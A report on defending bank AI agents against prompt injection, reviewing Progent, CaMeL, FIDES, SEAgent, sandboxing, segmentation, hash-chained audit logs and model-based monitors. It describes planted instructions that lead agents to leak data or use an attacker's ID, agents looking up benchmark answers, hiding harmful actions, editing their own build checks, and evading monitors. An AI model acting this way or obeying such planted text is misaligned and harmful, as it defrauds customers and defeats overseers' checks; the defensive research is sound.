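Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on a similar test called ASB. Without Progent, 39.9% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 70.3% on ASB. With it, the rates fell to 1.0% and 3.9%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. These tests used a deliberately bad case in which the approver accepted every expansion. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

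In June 2026, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses against a tougher attacker, which rewrites its planted text over six rounds, knowing only how often each version worked. Against GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defense and 7.7% with Progent. Progent also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by up to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. Progent did worse than in the original results, but a filter called PIGuard did far worse. PIGuard had blocked all the fixed attacks on the same model, but the rewritten ones succeeded 28.0% of the time.

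Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions. If an agent is allowed to choose among three suppliers, planted text can still push it toward one of them. Progent also doesn't check the agent's final answer, so a customer could receive a misleading reply.

### CaMeL: a plan that outside text can't change

With Progent, the model still chooses each call after reading any text an attacker has planted. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, makes the agent settle its plan before reading that text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* how CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models with different powers.

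The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program to carry out the task. The quarantined model reads emails and documents but has no tools. It can only return a value, such as an invoice number. Separate software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those records against the bank's rules.

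Suppose an employee asks whether the bank has paid the invoice in a supplier's latest email. The program reads the email, gets the invoice number from the quarantined model, looks up the payment and replies to the employee. If the email also contains an instruction to send the payment history to an outsider, that instruction may change what the quarantined model returns. But the program has no step that writes to outsiders, so the worst the model can do is return the wrong invoice number. Splitting the example agent works in much the same way, with the form in place of the program.

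An agent following the correct plan can still do damage if it uses a wrong value. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, asked an agent using CaMeL to open a front door to the owner's daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. Text planted in the message supplied the attacker's ID instead, and the agent carried out the plan with that ID. In a bank, an attacker could change the account number on an invoice. A rule could refuse any account number taken from an email, but it would also block honest invoices. Comparing the number with the supplier's existing record would be better.

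Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (October 2026) report the fullest recent measurements in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They adapted AgentDojo so that one agent hands out work to several specialists, then ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. They had turned off CaMeL's rules about values, so the improvement came only from separating the plan from the data. Most of the improvement was on older models. The attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% on GPT-4.1, whereas GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result probably reflects the weakness of the test's attacks more than the strength of the model, because stronger attacks have beaten every leading model.

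Agents complete far fewer tasks with CaMeL. On a separate test of multi-step professional tasks, completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model must write its program before it sees any data, so it can't adapt to unusual records. If the example agent's completion rate fell by 13.4 points, staff would have to handle about 54 more enquiries a day.

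CaMeL was also secure in other tests, but agents using it completed fewer tasks. Ma and colleagues found it the most effective of ten defenses overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of their five models. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks on newly written cases succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defense and 2.5% with CaMeL, but agents using CaMeL completed only 27.5% of their tasks. PromptArmor, which has a language model remove suspicious text, let through 7.5% of attacks, and agents using it completed 90% of their tasks. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, so there were probably only about 40 cases, and the gap between 2.5% and 7.5% could be two attacks. The gap in completed tasks is too large to attribute to the small number of cases.

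The few attacks that got past CaMeL in October all went through messages between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. Both the agent that queried the database and the agent in charge treated this text as data. But the agent in charge put the summary into its request to a third agent, which read the whole request as instructions from its user and emailed the data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing outside text through a separate channel that the privileged model never sees. After that change, no attack succeeded, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

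### FIDES and SEAgent: labels and forbidden flows

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which puts two labels on every piece of data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. The confidentiality label can be as simple as "public" or "secret", or a list of readers (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026).

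When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is labeled untrusted if either piece was untrusted, and readable only by people who may read both. Before a sensitive tool runs, software checks these labels against that tool's rule. A payment tool, for example, could reject any call that untrusted text has influenced.

One email from a stranger can make everything the agent does afterwards untrusted. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding data the model doesn't need to read. It stores the email under a name such as "message 1" and shows the model only that name. The model can then forward the email to an employee without reading it.

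On AgentDojo, FIDES carried out a wide range of tasks securely with "a modest loss in utility". In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's documentation lists three confidentiality labels: public, private and one tied to the user's identity. A bank that wanted to keep deal teams apart would need to specify who may read each deal's data.

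Ji and colleagues' own framework, SEAgent, appeared in January 2026. It uses mandatory access control, in which an organization sets central rules that programs have to follow. SEAgent labels tools, agents and databases instead of each piece of text. For example, one label records whether a tool's results are trustworthy, and another how sensitive its actions are. During a task, SEAgent keeps a graph of which agents and tools have passed information to each other, and it checks the graph for forbidden paths before each tool call. One rule blocks any path from an unchecked outside source to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change.

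SEAgent cut the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero. On the banking tasks alone, 51.39% succeeded without it. Ji and colleagues measured its effect on ordinary work with a different test, API-Bank, where the share of correct tool calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29%. The whole drop came from tasks that needed two tools, where the share fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. The share rose by about 2 points on single-tool tasks and from 66.67% to 77.78% on tasks with three or more tools.

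The tests for attacks were different from the tests for ordinary work, so the results don't show how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the rules would have blocked. This matters for a bank because the rule about outside sources would stop the original example agent from releasing any payment after it had read a customer's email, including all 8 genuine payments a day.

Banks would also need to change two of SEAgent's settings. It allows any call that no rule forbids, so a harmful call goes through if no rule covers it. When it asks a user about a suspicious path, the user can permanently allow that pattern, so an employee in a hurry could remove a control.

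### An information barrier for an agent that reads both sides

Labels could help when a compliance agent has to read messages from both sides of an information barrier. Suppose Priya and Tom discuss a takeover in a deal channel, Carla and Dan discuss share prices in a trading channel, and Eve, a compliance officer, may read both.

| Source of the agent's text | Who may read it | Can the agent post it in the trading channel? |
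|---|---|---|
| Trading channel only | Carla, Dan and Eve | Yes |
| Deal channel only | Priya, Tom and Eve | No |
| Both channels | Eve | No |

The software allows the agent to post a text in a channel only if every member of the channel is allowed to read it. Only Eve may read a summary that draws on both channels, so the agent can send it to her and nobody else. The same check applies to the recipients of an email. In SEAgent, the bank would instead write a rule against any path from the deal channel to the trading channel, and another for each other way of reaching a trader.

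Once the agent has read a deal message, everything it writes in that session carries the deal team's label, including an answer to Carla about an unrelated share. The bank can start a new session for her question or hide the deal messages from the model, as FIDES does.

Labels don't stop the agent from guessing. If an agent worked out a takeover from an escrow account and a remark about Tulsa, those records would have ordinary labels, so its guess would too. A refusal can also reveal information, because Carla may suspect a deal if the agent answers her questions about every company except one. FIDES's guarantee, "explicit secrecy", covers data that the agent copies into its output but not what someone can infer from its behavior. An agent that serves traders is therefore safer with no access to deal messages. Labels make more sense for the few agents, such as Eve's, that can't do their job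 without both.

### Who writes the rules

A bank with 200 agents and 20 tools for each would have 4,000 pairs of agent and tool, many of which need several rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Staff may never notice a rule that is too loose, though they will soon report one that is too strict.

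Labels reduce the number of rules, because a rule can refer to "any highly sensitive tool" instead of naming each one. Ji and colleagues used the same four rules for all 74 tools in AgentDojo. A language model proposed the labels and people corrected them, but every label still has to be right. In ordinary API-Bank tasks, SEAgent blocked two harmless requests because a Wikipedia tool had the label for unchecked content. One of those requests was probably as routine as booking an appointment.

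Progent lets an organization set permanent rules alongside the ones a model writes for each task, and a task rule can't allow a call that a permanent rule forbids. A bank could have people write and review the few permanent rules that protect money and confidential data, such as the payment rule, and have a model write the narrower rules for each task. If the model made a mistake, the agent might have more access than the task needs, but not more than the permanent rules allow.

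### Tasks whose needs aren't known in advance

Some tasks change as the agent works. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a programmer asks an agent to comment on a reported bug, then asks it to summarize the bug. The second request needs different permissions, but by then the agent has read text from strangers, which could influence the permissions it gets. Starting again with an empty context is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned.

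Vague requests also make attacks easier. In Ma and colleagues' test of GPT-4o-mini with no defense, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to something the agent would read, such as a to-do list. They succeeded 63.9% and 43.3% of the time in the two groups of tasks with more precise requests. Progent kept the rate at or below 11% in all three groups, partly because for many open-ended tasks it gave the agent only tools that read data. This restriction leaves an attacker little to exploit, but it also prevents the agent from finishing the to-do list.

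A bank can often make the request more precise. The form's fixed list of questions does this for payment enquiries. A fixed list won't work for a fraud investigation, because nobody knows which accounts the agent will need until it has traced the payments. The agent could start with the accounts named in the case and ask an investigator before opening each new one. That would be slower, but investigators would understand what they were approving.

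### Harmful sequences of permitted steps

An agent can cause harm by combining actions that are each permitted. Suppose it is allowed to update a customer's email address and to send statements to the address on record. If a thief gets it to change the address to the thief's own and then send a statement, the thief receives the customer's statement even though each call passes its own check.

CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks the whole plan before any of it runs. It uses a model checker, a program that examines every path the plan could take. Its rules are in temporal logic, which can express the order of events. For example, **AG**(release ⇒ approved) means that on every path, at every step, a release happens only if someone has already approved it.

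The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts. In one, the agent disconnected a computer from the network before confirming it was the right one. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL that checked one call at a time caught one. The researchers had designed the plans to get past checks on single calls, so the result shows that such sequences exist but not how common they are. A gateway that records earlier calls could catch some of them, just as the payment rule tracks approvals and totals. It would have difficulty enforcing a requirement to do something later, such as closing every alert the agent opens, because no single call breaks the rule.

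Strict rules also block legitimate tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL and CaMeLoT blocked the same 17 tasks, including six of the 16 banking tasks.

A bank can check a whole plan only if the agent makes one in advance, and most agents choose each step as they go. A harmful sequence of actions can also span several agents or days, so that each plan contains only a harmless part.

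### Trading agents without outside limits

In trading, a bank may need limits that cover many agents at once, because hundreds of agents selling together can crash a share's price even if each sale alone would do little harm. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviews 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the seven with released code had a check outside the language model that enforced a position limit (a cap on the size of a holding) or a stop-loss (a rule that sells a holding once it has lost a set amount).

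These were research designs, not agents at banks. None of the released code could place an order with a broker, so its developers had less reason to add limits than a bank would. Four of the seven now support newer models, and TradingAgents, the most widely used, runs on GPT-6 Sol by default. Newer models could not have improved the ratings, because Wang and Saxena rated only controls outside the model, so the review isn't evidence that newer models trade just as badly. The review does show that a developer who upgrades only the model still has no position limit.

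Wang and Saxena also simulated what could happen without these limits. Three recent models each sold their whole holding after reading one fake headline. When 400 agents that behaved this way traded in a simulated market, the headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 runs with a fake headline. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model prevented the crashes. The simulation was harsh because every agent sold everything in a single order at nearly the same time. But copies of one agent that read the same news might well act together, and a bank could count the shares they sell toward one shared total, as the payment rule does with the money they release.

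## Separating agents from critical systems

The payment rule protects the bank only if every payment release goes through the policy gateway. If the payments agent's machine could also connect directly to the payment system, an agent that found a working password could release money without any of the checks. Segmentation closes routes like this by limiting which systems each machine can connect to. A bank needs several layers of segmentation because each layer leaves some routes open.

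### Five layers of separation

| Layer | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A disposable environment for each task | Planted text or files affecting later tasks | Anything the agent sends or saves elsewhere before the task ends |
| A short list of permitted outside addresses | Connections to an attacker's server | Data sent to an address on the list, and email |
| Separate test and live systems | Test runs damaging live systems | Code that the bank moves into live use |
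| Read-only copies of data | Changes to the bank's records | Leaks of anything in the copy |
| A single route to tools | Calls that skip the gateway's checks | Harmful calls that pass the checks |

A disposable environment is an isolated machine, often a container, that the bank creates for one task and then deletes. The reading agent would get a new one for each of its 400 daily enquiries, so an instruction planted in one customer's attachment couldn't affect the next customer's enquiry. This protection fails if the agent keeps notes between tasks, because the notes could carry the instruction over. Christodorescu and colleagues include an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory among their 11 case studies.

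The bank enforces a short list of allowed outside addresses by sending all outgoing traffic through a proxy, a server that refuses any address not on the list. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in locked-down environments, used a list of 205 internet domains that programmers commonly need. A firewall rejected any traffic that did not go through the proxy. Before each agent started, automatic probes checked that every restriction worked, that attempts to bypass it failed, and that permitted operations still succeeded. A bank could run similar probes whenever it creates an environment.

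The firewall is necessary because an agent may be able to change its own proxy settings. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, notes that the model can see and remove these settings, so the network itself has to block the traffic.

Agents may use an open route even when nobody is attacking them. *Arctic-SWE* cites tests by the coding-tool company Cursor in which agents could find published solutions online or in a project's history. When Cursor closed both routes, its own model's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0% and another model's from 87.1% to 73.0%, evidently because the agents had been looking up some of the answers.

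The example's two agents need only one outside address, the model supplier's, rather than 205 domains. They need none if the bank runs the model itself. If the bank rents the model, everything an agent reads still goes to the supplier, however well the bank isolates the agent's machine.

An agent that can send email can get around the list of addresses. It passes its message to the bank's own mail server, which delivers it outside. The agent's machine never connects to an outside address, so the proxy can't block the message. In the example, the bank avoids this problem because neither agent can send email.

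In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) studied the same problem with a coding agent that had to upload a status report. When the agent's environment blocked network access, no attacks caused harm, but ordinary work succeeded in only 6 of 8 cases in one set and 12 of 24 in another. Adding an approved upload channel made the uploads work again but also let secrets out. Checking the contents of each upload caught most leaks without blocking ordinary work, though two attacks still got through. The study was small and used a single model.

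Little other research covers outgoing traffic. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, puts only one paper in that category. That paper's design resembles the form that connects the example's two agents. One filter converts incoming messages into a fixed structure, and another limits outgoing information to the detail the task requires. Together, the filters substantially reduced successful attacks in simulations.

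Separate test systems let a bank try out a new version of the payments agent without risking real money. These systems need their own credentials, and they need invented customer records because a thief can steal real ones from a test database as easily as from a live one. The separation ends when the bank moves tested code into live use, so someone has to review the code then.

Giving the payments agent a read-only copy of the customer database prevents it from changing a supplier's account number. The bank can also leave out fields the agent doesn't need, such as birth dates. But if the bank refreshes the copy only at night, it may be out of date by the afternoon. The copy might show that a payment is on hold for a mismatched name when the bank has since found signs of fraud, so the gateway still has to read the reason for the hold from the live payment system.

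The bank also has to make the gateway the only route to its tools. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested a layered design for coding agents that includes a similar checkpoint. When the researchers used the checkpoint alone, all 10 attacks that went around it succeeded. With every layer in place, 58 of 74 attacks failed, 14 went to a person for a decision, and 2 succeeded. Those two sent data out through the checkpoint in a form its scan for suspicious patterns couldn't catch.

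*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict version of the single route for security teams at financial firms. Each task starts with a record of who is asking, which data they may see and which tools they may use. Software refuses any call that arrives without this record. One agent can pass another a narrower version of the record, but never a broader one. The researchers haven't yet shown that the design works in production.

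Goldman Sachs already does something similar for information barriers. In *Goldman CIO Marco Argenti on the Warp-Speed Improvements in AI* (2026), an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, Argenti said that each agent needs a badge that subjects it to the same information barriers as any other application. The bank checks the badge at the source of the data, so two sessions of the same model can access different files.

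### How a shared service undoes the separation

Two environments are separate only if nothing written in one can affect the other. A firewall might block every direct connection between a bank's test and live systems while both still download software packages from the same server. If an agent in the test system can upload a package to that server, a live system may later install and run it. The firewall won't prevent this, because it allows both systems to connect to the package server.

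Suppose ten environments share one package server, and each can upload and download. Each environment can affect the other nine, which makes 90 routes, although a network diagram shows only ten links. If only one environment can upload, there are nine routes. If none can upload and a separate process adds packages after a review, no routes remain unless the server's own software has a flaw. The bank can reduce the risk from such a flaw by giving agents a package server that no other system uses. *Arctic-SWE* describes a package proxy limited to the agents' own environments.

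A shared credential can have the same effect. If the test and live databases accept the same password, an agent that finds it in a test script can log in to the live database, unless the network blocks the connection. Each environment needs its own credentials and should reject those from other environments.

Login servers, backup systems and monitoring tools can also connect environments that look separate. To find these connections, the bank can list every service that more than one environment uses, then check who can write to it and which systems act on what they read from it. The bank can also upload a harmless marked file from the test environment and check whether it appears in the live one.

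### The example agent's map after segmentation

The original agent had nine routes to eight systems, including two to the reporting database. The bank has since split the agent in two and moved the daily reports to a separate program. Suppose the bank now changes the password that a colleague pasted into the chat channel, and blocks both agents' machines from connecting to anything their work doesn't require.

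| Original route | After segmentation |
|---|---|
| Shared mailbox | Reading agent only, without the ability to send |
| Chat channel | Reading agent only |
| Chat channel to reporting database | Removed |
| Customer records | Payments agent only, one record at a time from a read-only copy |
| Code repository | Removed |
| Code repository to build pipeline | Removed |
| Code repository to build pipeline to reporting database | Removed |
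| Code repository to build pipeline to package server | Removed |
| Payment release | Payments agent only, through the gateway |

The bank has removed five of the nine routes, and its agents can now reach four systems instead of eight. Four of the five routes depended on access to the code repository, which the bank has taken away. The new password closed the fifth. If someone later pastes another database password into the chat, the network block will keep that route closed, because the reading agent's machine can't connect to the database.

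The new map also adds a link, the form that the reading agent sends to the payments agent. Money can still leave, up to the daily cap.

### Safeguards for coding agents

A programmer might still use a coding agent to maintain the report scripts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* identifies planted instructions as the main threat to such agents, and says they can come from a repository, a proposed code change, a project's history or a file of instructions for agents. The agent should therefore be able to read only the repository it is working on, not the programmer's email or chat, and that repository should contain no credentials.

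The agent's code should run in a disposable environment with invented customer records. The bank also has to check which parts of the agent run inside the sandbox, the isolated area that restricts what programs can read, change and connect to. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs, not its file tools, MCP servers or hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points). To restrict those as well, the bank has to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

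Code from a sandbox can still do harm outside it. *Names Are Not Objects* included eight attacks in which the agent planted a file and a developer later ran it outside the sandbox. All eight succeeded against a sandbox that covered only commands.

A person therefore has to review the code before anyone runs it on a live system. Argenti says that AI at Goldman can only submit a pull request, a proposed change that a more senior person has to approve. The build pipeline then runs security and technology-risk checks. Employees can't get around this by having an AI write a program for their own computers, because Goldman's computers block programs that lack the required digital signature.

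Many pipelines test a proposed change before anyone has read it. If those tests use the login to the reporting database, a malicious script can query the database before a reviewer sees it. The tests should run without live credentials, and the pipeline should use the database login only after a person has approved the script.

A coding agent must not be able to change its own build rules, permissions or logs. If it can edit the build rules, it might delete a security check that keeps failing, perhaps because that is the quickest way to finish. An agent that can edit its permissions can give itself more access, and one that can edit its logs can erase the evidence. A reviewer may not catch these changes in time, because a change to a settings file on the agent's machine can take effect as soon as the agent saves it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack that made the coding agent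 Amp run arbitrary commands. They class it as a failure of tamper resistance, meaning the attacker could influence a part of the system that its security depended on.

The bank should keep build rules in a repository that the agent can't change, and keep permissions and logs on other machines. Some coding tools already provide part of this separation. By default, the code editor Zed stops its agent's commands from writing outside the project or making network requests. It also keeps them out of the folder where Git, the program that tracks code changes, stores a project's history and settings.

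### Measured effects of sandboxing

A sandboxed agent can work with fewer interruptions because it has to ask permission only for actions outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Both companies sell coding agents, and neither figure measures security directly.

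Fewer prompts may still improve security, because the professional testers in the approval experiment became less careful as the number of requests grew. At Anthropic's rate of reduction, 50 prompts in a session would fall to 8.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) measured the effect on attacks more directly by testing nine security mechanisms in six harnesses, the programs that run coding agents. Blocking the network and making files read-only both reduced successful attacks but made the agents much less useful. Lists of permitted commands also reduced attacks and made the agents only slightly less useful, while lists of forbidden commands reduced attacks and made the agents slightly more useful. Automatically approving the agent's actions made attacks more successful in all six harnesses.

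Command lists did badly in *Names Are Not Objects*, although those results suggest they give good protection with little disruption. A set of rules that included permitted commands and addresses blocked only 8 of the paper's 74 attacks, and a sandbox for commands blocked 18. A bank can use command lists as an extra layer, but it shouldn't rely on them alone. Blocking the network interferes least with agents like the two in the example, which have no reason to fetch anything from the internet.

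### Who may use coding agents at Goldman Sachs and BNY

In October 2026, Goldman stopped most of its traders and bankers from using Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub coding tools. State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, says engineers kept their access. So did the bank's "strats", who work across trading, quantitative research and software engineering. PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) says Goldman made the change for reasons of productivity and risk management.

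Traders have used coding agents to monitor clients' trades and model market moves. An agent on a trader's computer typically has the trader's access, which may include confidential client information. A trader's private script might also skip the review and testing that an engineer's code usually goes through before it reaches anything important, and the trader may be unable to tell whether the script is safe.

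The productivity argument is less obvious, because traders could build a first version of a tool without waiting for an engineer, and Argenti was praising the results as recently as July. But he seems to judge AI mainly by finished software. *Goldman Sachs’ tech boss says tracking individual AI usage isn’t useful* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Argenti watches how fast the bank's 12,000 engineers turn an idea into a working product. Traders' tools could slow that down if engineers have to rewrite them.

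BNY lets many more of its employees build with AI. Fortune (2025) reported that they could create their own agents on Eliza, the bank's internal AI platform, which now runs more than 400 AI-enabled solutions, according to PYMNTS. Chief executive Robin Vince says "adoption and embedding" will determine whether many firms succeed with AI (Ni, 2026, *BNY*). Employees know which parts of their work waste time, so wide access may turn up uses that a central team would miss. Goldman's own analysts estimate that AI could raise BNY's earnings per share by about 19%, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents*. That is a forecast of what automation might do, and it doesn't show that letting everyone build would cause the gain.

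BNY still limits what its agents can do, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026). The article gives an example similar to the payment-enquiries agent, in which a fund manager emails at 2 a.m. about a transfer that hasn't settled, and an agent reads the message and retrieves the records.

Other banks also limit access by platform or job. The Japanese bank MUFG built its own alternative to Claude Code. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds those developers responsible for the code they commit, which protects the bank only if they read that code carefully.

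Goldman's and BNY's approaches are more alike than they appear in the headlines. Goldman's in-house AI assistant is still available across the firm, and BNY's employees build on a platform where the bank can apply the same limits to every agent. Goldman's restriction makes sense for a coding agent that runs on a trader's computer with the trader's access. The risk-based case for the restriction would be much weaker if traders could use the agent in a disposable environment, with copied data and no connection to live systems.

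## Recording what agents do and spotting misuse

The payments agent can still release up to $50,000 a day through the policy gateway, so the bank needs to be able to check what the agent did and notice when something goes wrong. JPMorganChase argues that controls on agents must produce "tamper-evident, complete runtime records" for audits and investigations.

### What a record needs

An investigator should be able to reconstruct a tool call without asking the agent about it. For the release of payment 4471, the gateway might write this entry:

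| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | December 1, 2026, 10:41:53 |
| Agent | Payments agent, code version 3.2 |
| Model | Version 5.1, as reported by the supplier |
| Acting for | Customer 88213 |
| Task | Enquiry form 217, "Why is this payment late?" |
| Data read | Customer 88213's record and payment 4471, both at 10:38 |
| Tool and values | release_payment, reference 4471 |
| Payment details | $8,000 to the account ending 0192, from the payment system |
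| Rule applied | Payment rule, version 12, all eight checks passed |
| Approval | Ben, 10:41:52, for payment 4471, $8,000 and the account ending 0192 |
| Result | Released, confirmation number 90366 |

The version numbers matter because the bank may have changed the model or the rule by the time anyone investigates. The gateway should also record refused calls. The agent's request to release payment 4502, which the bank was holding for suspected fraud, could be the first sign of an attack.

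Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that a draft internet standard for agent identity sets a minimum of seven fields for audit records. These include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so a bank that recorded only the minimum might be unable to tell an honest payment from a theft.

The approval also has to cover the exact payment. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, an agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The agent's log contains the click, but that doesn't prove a person authorized the email, because the authorization server has no record of anyone permitting that file to go to that recipient.

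*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also recording the prompts, the cost of each call and an identifier that links all the steps of a task. The systems' clocks have to agree, or an approval may appear to come after the payment it authorized.

### Storage the agent can't alter

The gateway should send each entry to a separate log server, where it can add entries but not change or delete them. The agent should have no login to that server. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

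An administrator or a thief might still get into the log server, so the bank also needs a way to detect changes to the log. One method is to link the entries with hashes. A hash is a short value that a program calculates from data, and changing the data almost always changes the hash. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it.

Real systems use a method such as SHA-256, but a simpler rule shows how the links work. For each payment, we multiply the previous hash by 3, add the payment's reference number and its amount in dollars, and keep the last four digits. The chain starts from 1000.

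| Entry | Payment | Amount | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4468 | $6,000 | 3,000 + 4,468 + 6,000 = 13,468 | 3468 |
| 2 | 4471 | $8,000 | 10,404 + 4,471 + 8,000 = 22,875 | 2875 |
| 3 | 4502 | $5,000 | 8,625 + 4,502 + 5,000 = 18,127 | 8127 |

If someone changes the $8,000 in entry 2 to $800, the calculation gives 5675, which doesn't match the stored hash of 2875. If the person replaces that hash too, entry 3 should have the hash 6527, but the log still has 8127. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate the hash of every later entry.

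The simple rule would miss a change of exactly $10,000, because the last four digits would stay the same. In practice, nobody can find a change that leaves a SHA-256 hash the same. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working version in which a program recalculates the whole chain of hashes and reports the first mismatch.

Someone with full control of the log server could still rewrite the entire chain. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, notes that the bank can detect this only if it keeps the latest hash somewhere else. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a log kept within one organization requires trusting whoever runs it. The bank could send the latest hash to an outside timestamping service every hour, which would reveal nothing about customers.

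### What a hash chain misses

A hash chain protects entries after the software has written them, but it can't show that they were true or complete. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made the program that runs a coding agent falsify its own log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Logs can also be incomplete without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, left tool calls out of its logs in 19 of 28 runs with one model. It had rejected some of the model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections.

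To detect altered logs, Dai and colleagues kept a second log outside the program that runs the agent. Comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In a similar test, people who read only the first log noticed 37% of altered records. The researchers made the alterations themselves and used only coding tasks, but a bank can easily apply the same idea to payments because the payment system already keeps its own records.

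Each night, the bank can compare the gateway's log with the payment system's list of releases. If the payment system lists nine releases from the agent's account and the gateway's log has eight, either a payment bypassed the gateway or the gateway lost an entry. If the log has a release that the payment system lacks, the payment may have failed or the entry may be false.

### Why written reasoning is not proof

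Many models write out their reasoning before they choose a tool, which can help an investigator. If an agent wrote "the report login has expired, so I'll try the password from the chat," the bank would know where to look.

But the model also generates the reasoning, which may not describe what led to the tool call. A planted instruction can influence the explanation as well as the action, and agents in Gray Swan's contest sometimes hid harmful actions from their users. Some AI companies also give customers only a summary of the reasoning.

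The bank should therefore check the agent's stated reasoning against other records. If the agent wrote that it released a payment after confirming the account name, the log should contain a lookup of that name. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatically flagging differences between an agent's stated intent and its actions.

Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the automated check in Claude Code, because an agent could use them to make it look as if the user had already agreed to a dangerous action. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and tool results made the check worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

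### Fixed rules and unusual behavior

Fixed rules work best for events that should never happen. The bank could raise an alert whenever the payments agent's token is used from another machine or a release has no matching enquiry form. It could also put a fake customer record in the database and a fake password in the chat channel. No genuine task needs either, so any attempt to use one deserves attention.

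Rules can't catch misuse nobody anticipated, so a bank can also measure an agent's normal behavior and look for changes in which tools it uses, how often it uses them and what values it enters. Suppose the payments agent makes an average of 8 release requests a day, and requests arrive independently. An alert set at 17 requests would go off by chance on about one day in 270. The alert would catch a sudden flood, but a thief who added two requests a day could go unnoticed.

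Normal behavior also changes when the bank upgrades the model or gives the agent new work. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that compares groups of agent runs and shows people which actions are unusually common in one group. A bank could compare runs from the week before an upgrade with runs from the week after. This could uncover a new kind of misbehavior without anyone defining it first, though a person still has to decide whether the difference matters.

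### A second model as a monitor

A second model can judge actions that are hard to describe in a rule. In Anthropic's check for Claude Code, a fast filter looks at each risky call, and a slower stage reasons about the calls that the filter flagged.

| Anthropic's results, March 2026 | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond the user's wishes missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
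| Artificial attempts to leak data missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduced false alarms but missed dangerous actions more often. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. A bank can avoid some of these mistakes by giving the monitor the approval record, so it doesn't have to infer consent from a conversation.

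Anthropic reported in August that the check's miss rate on artificial attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had since fallen from 12% to 7%. The check does much worse when the limits of a task are unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous situations, where the check missed 81% of unauthorized actions and blocked 19.8% of authorized ones. A monitor for payment releases should do better if the bank gives it a precise rule.

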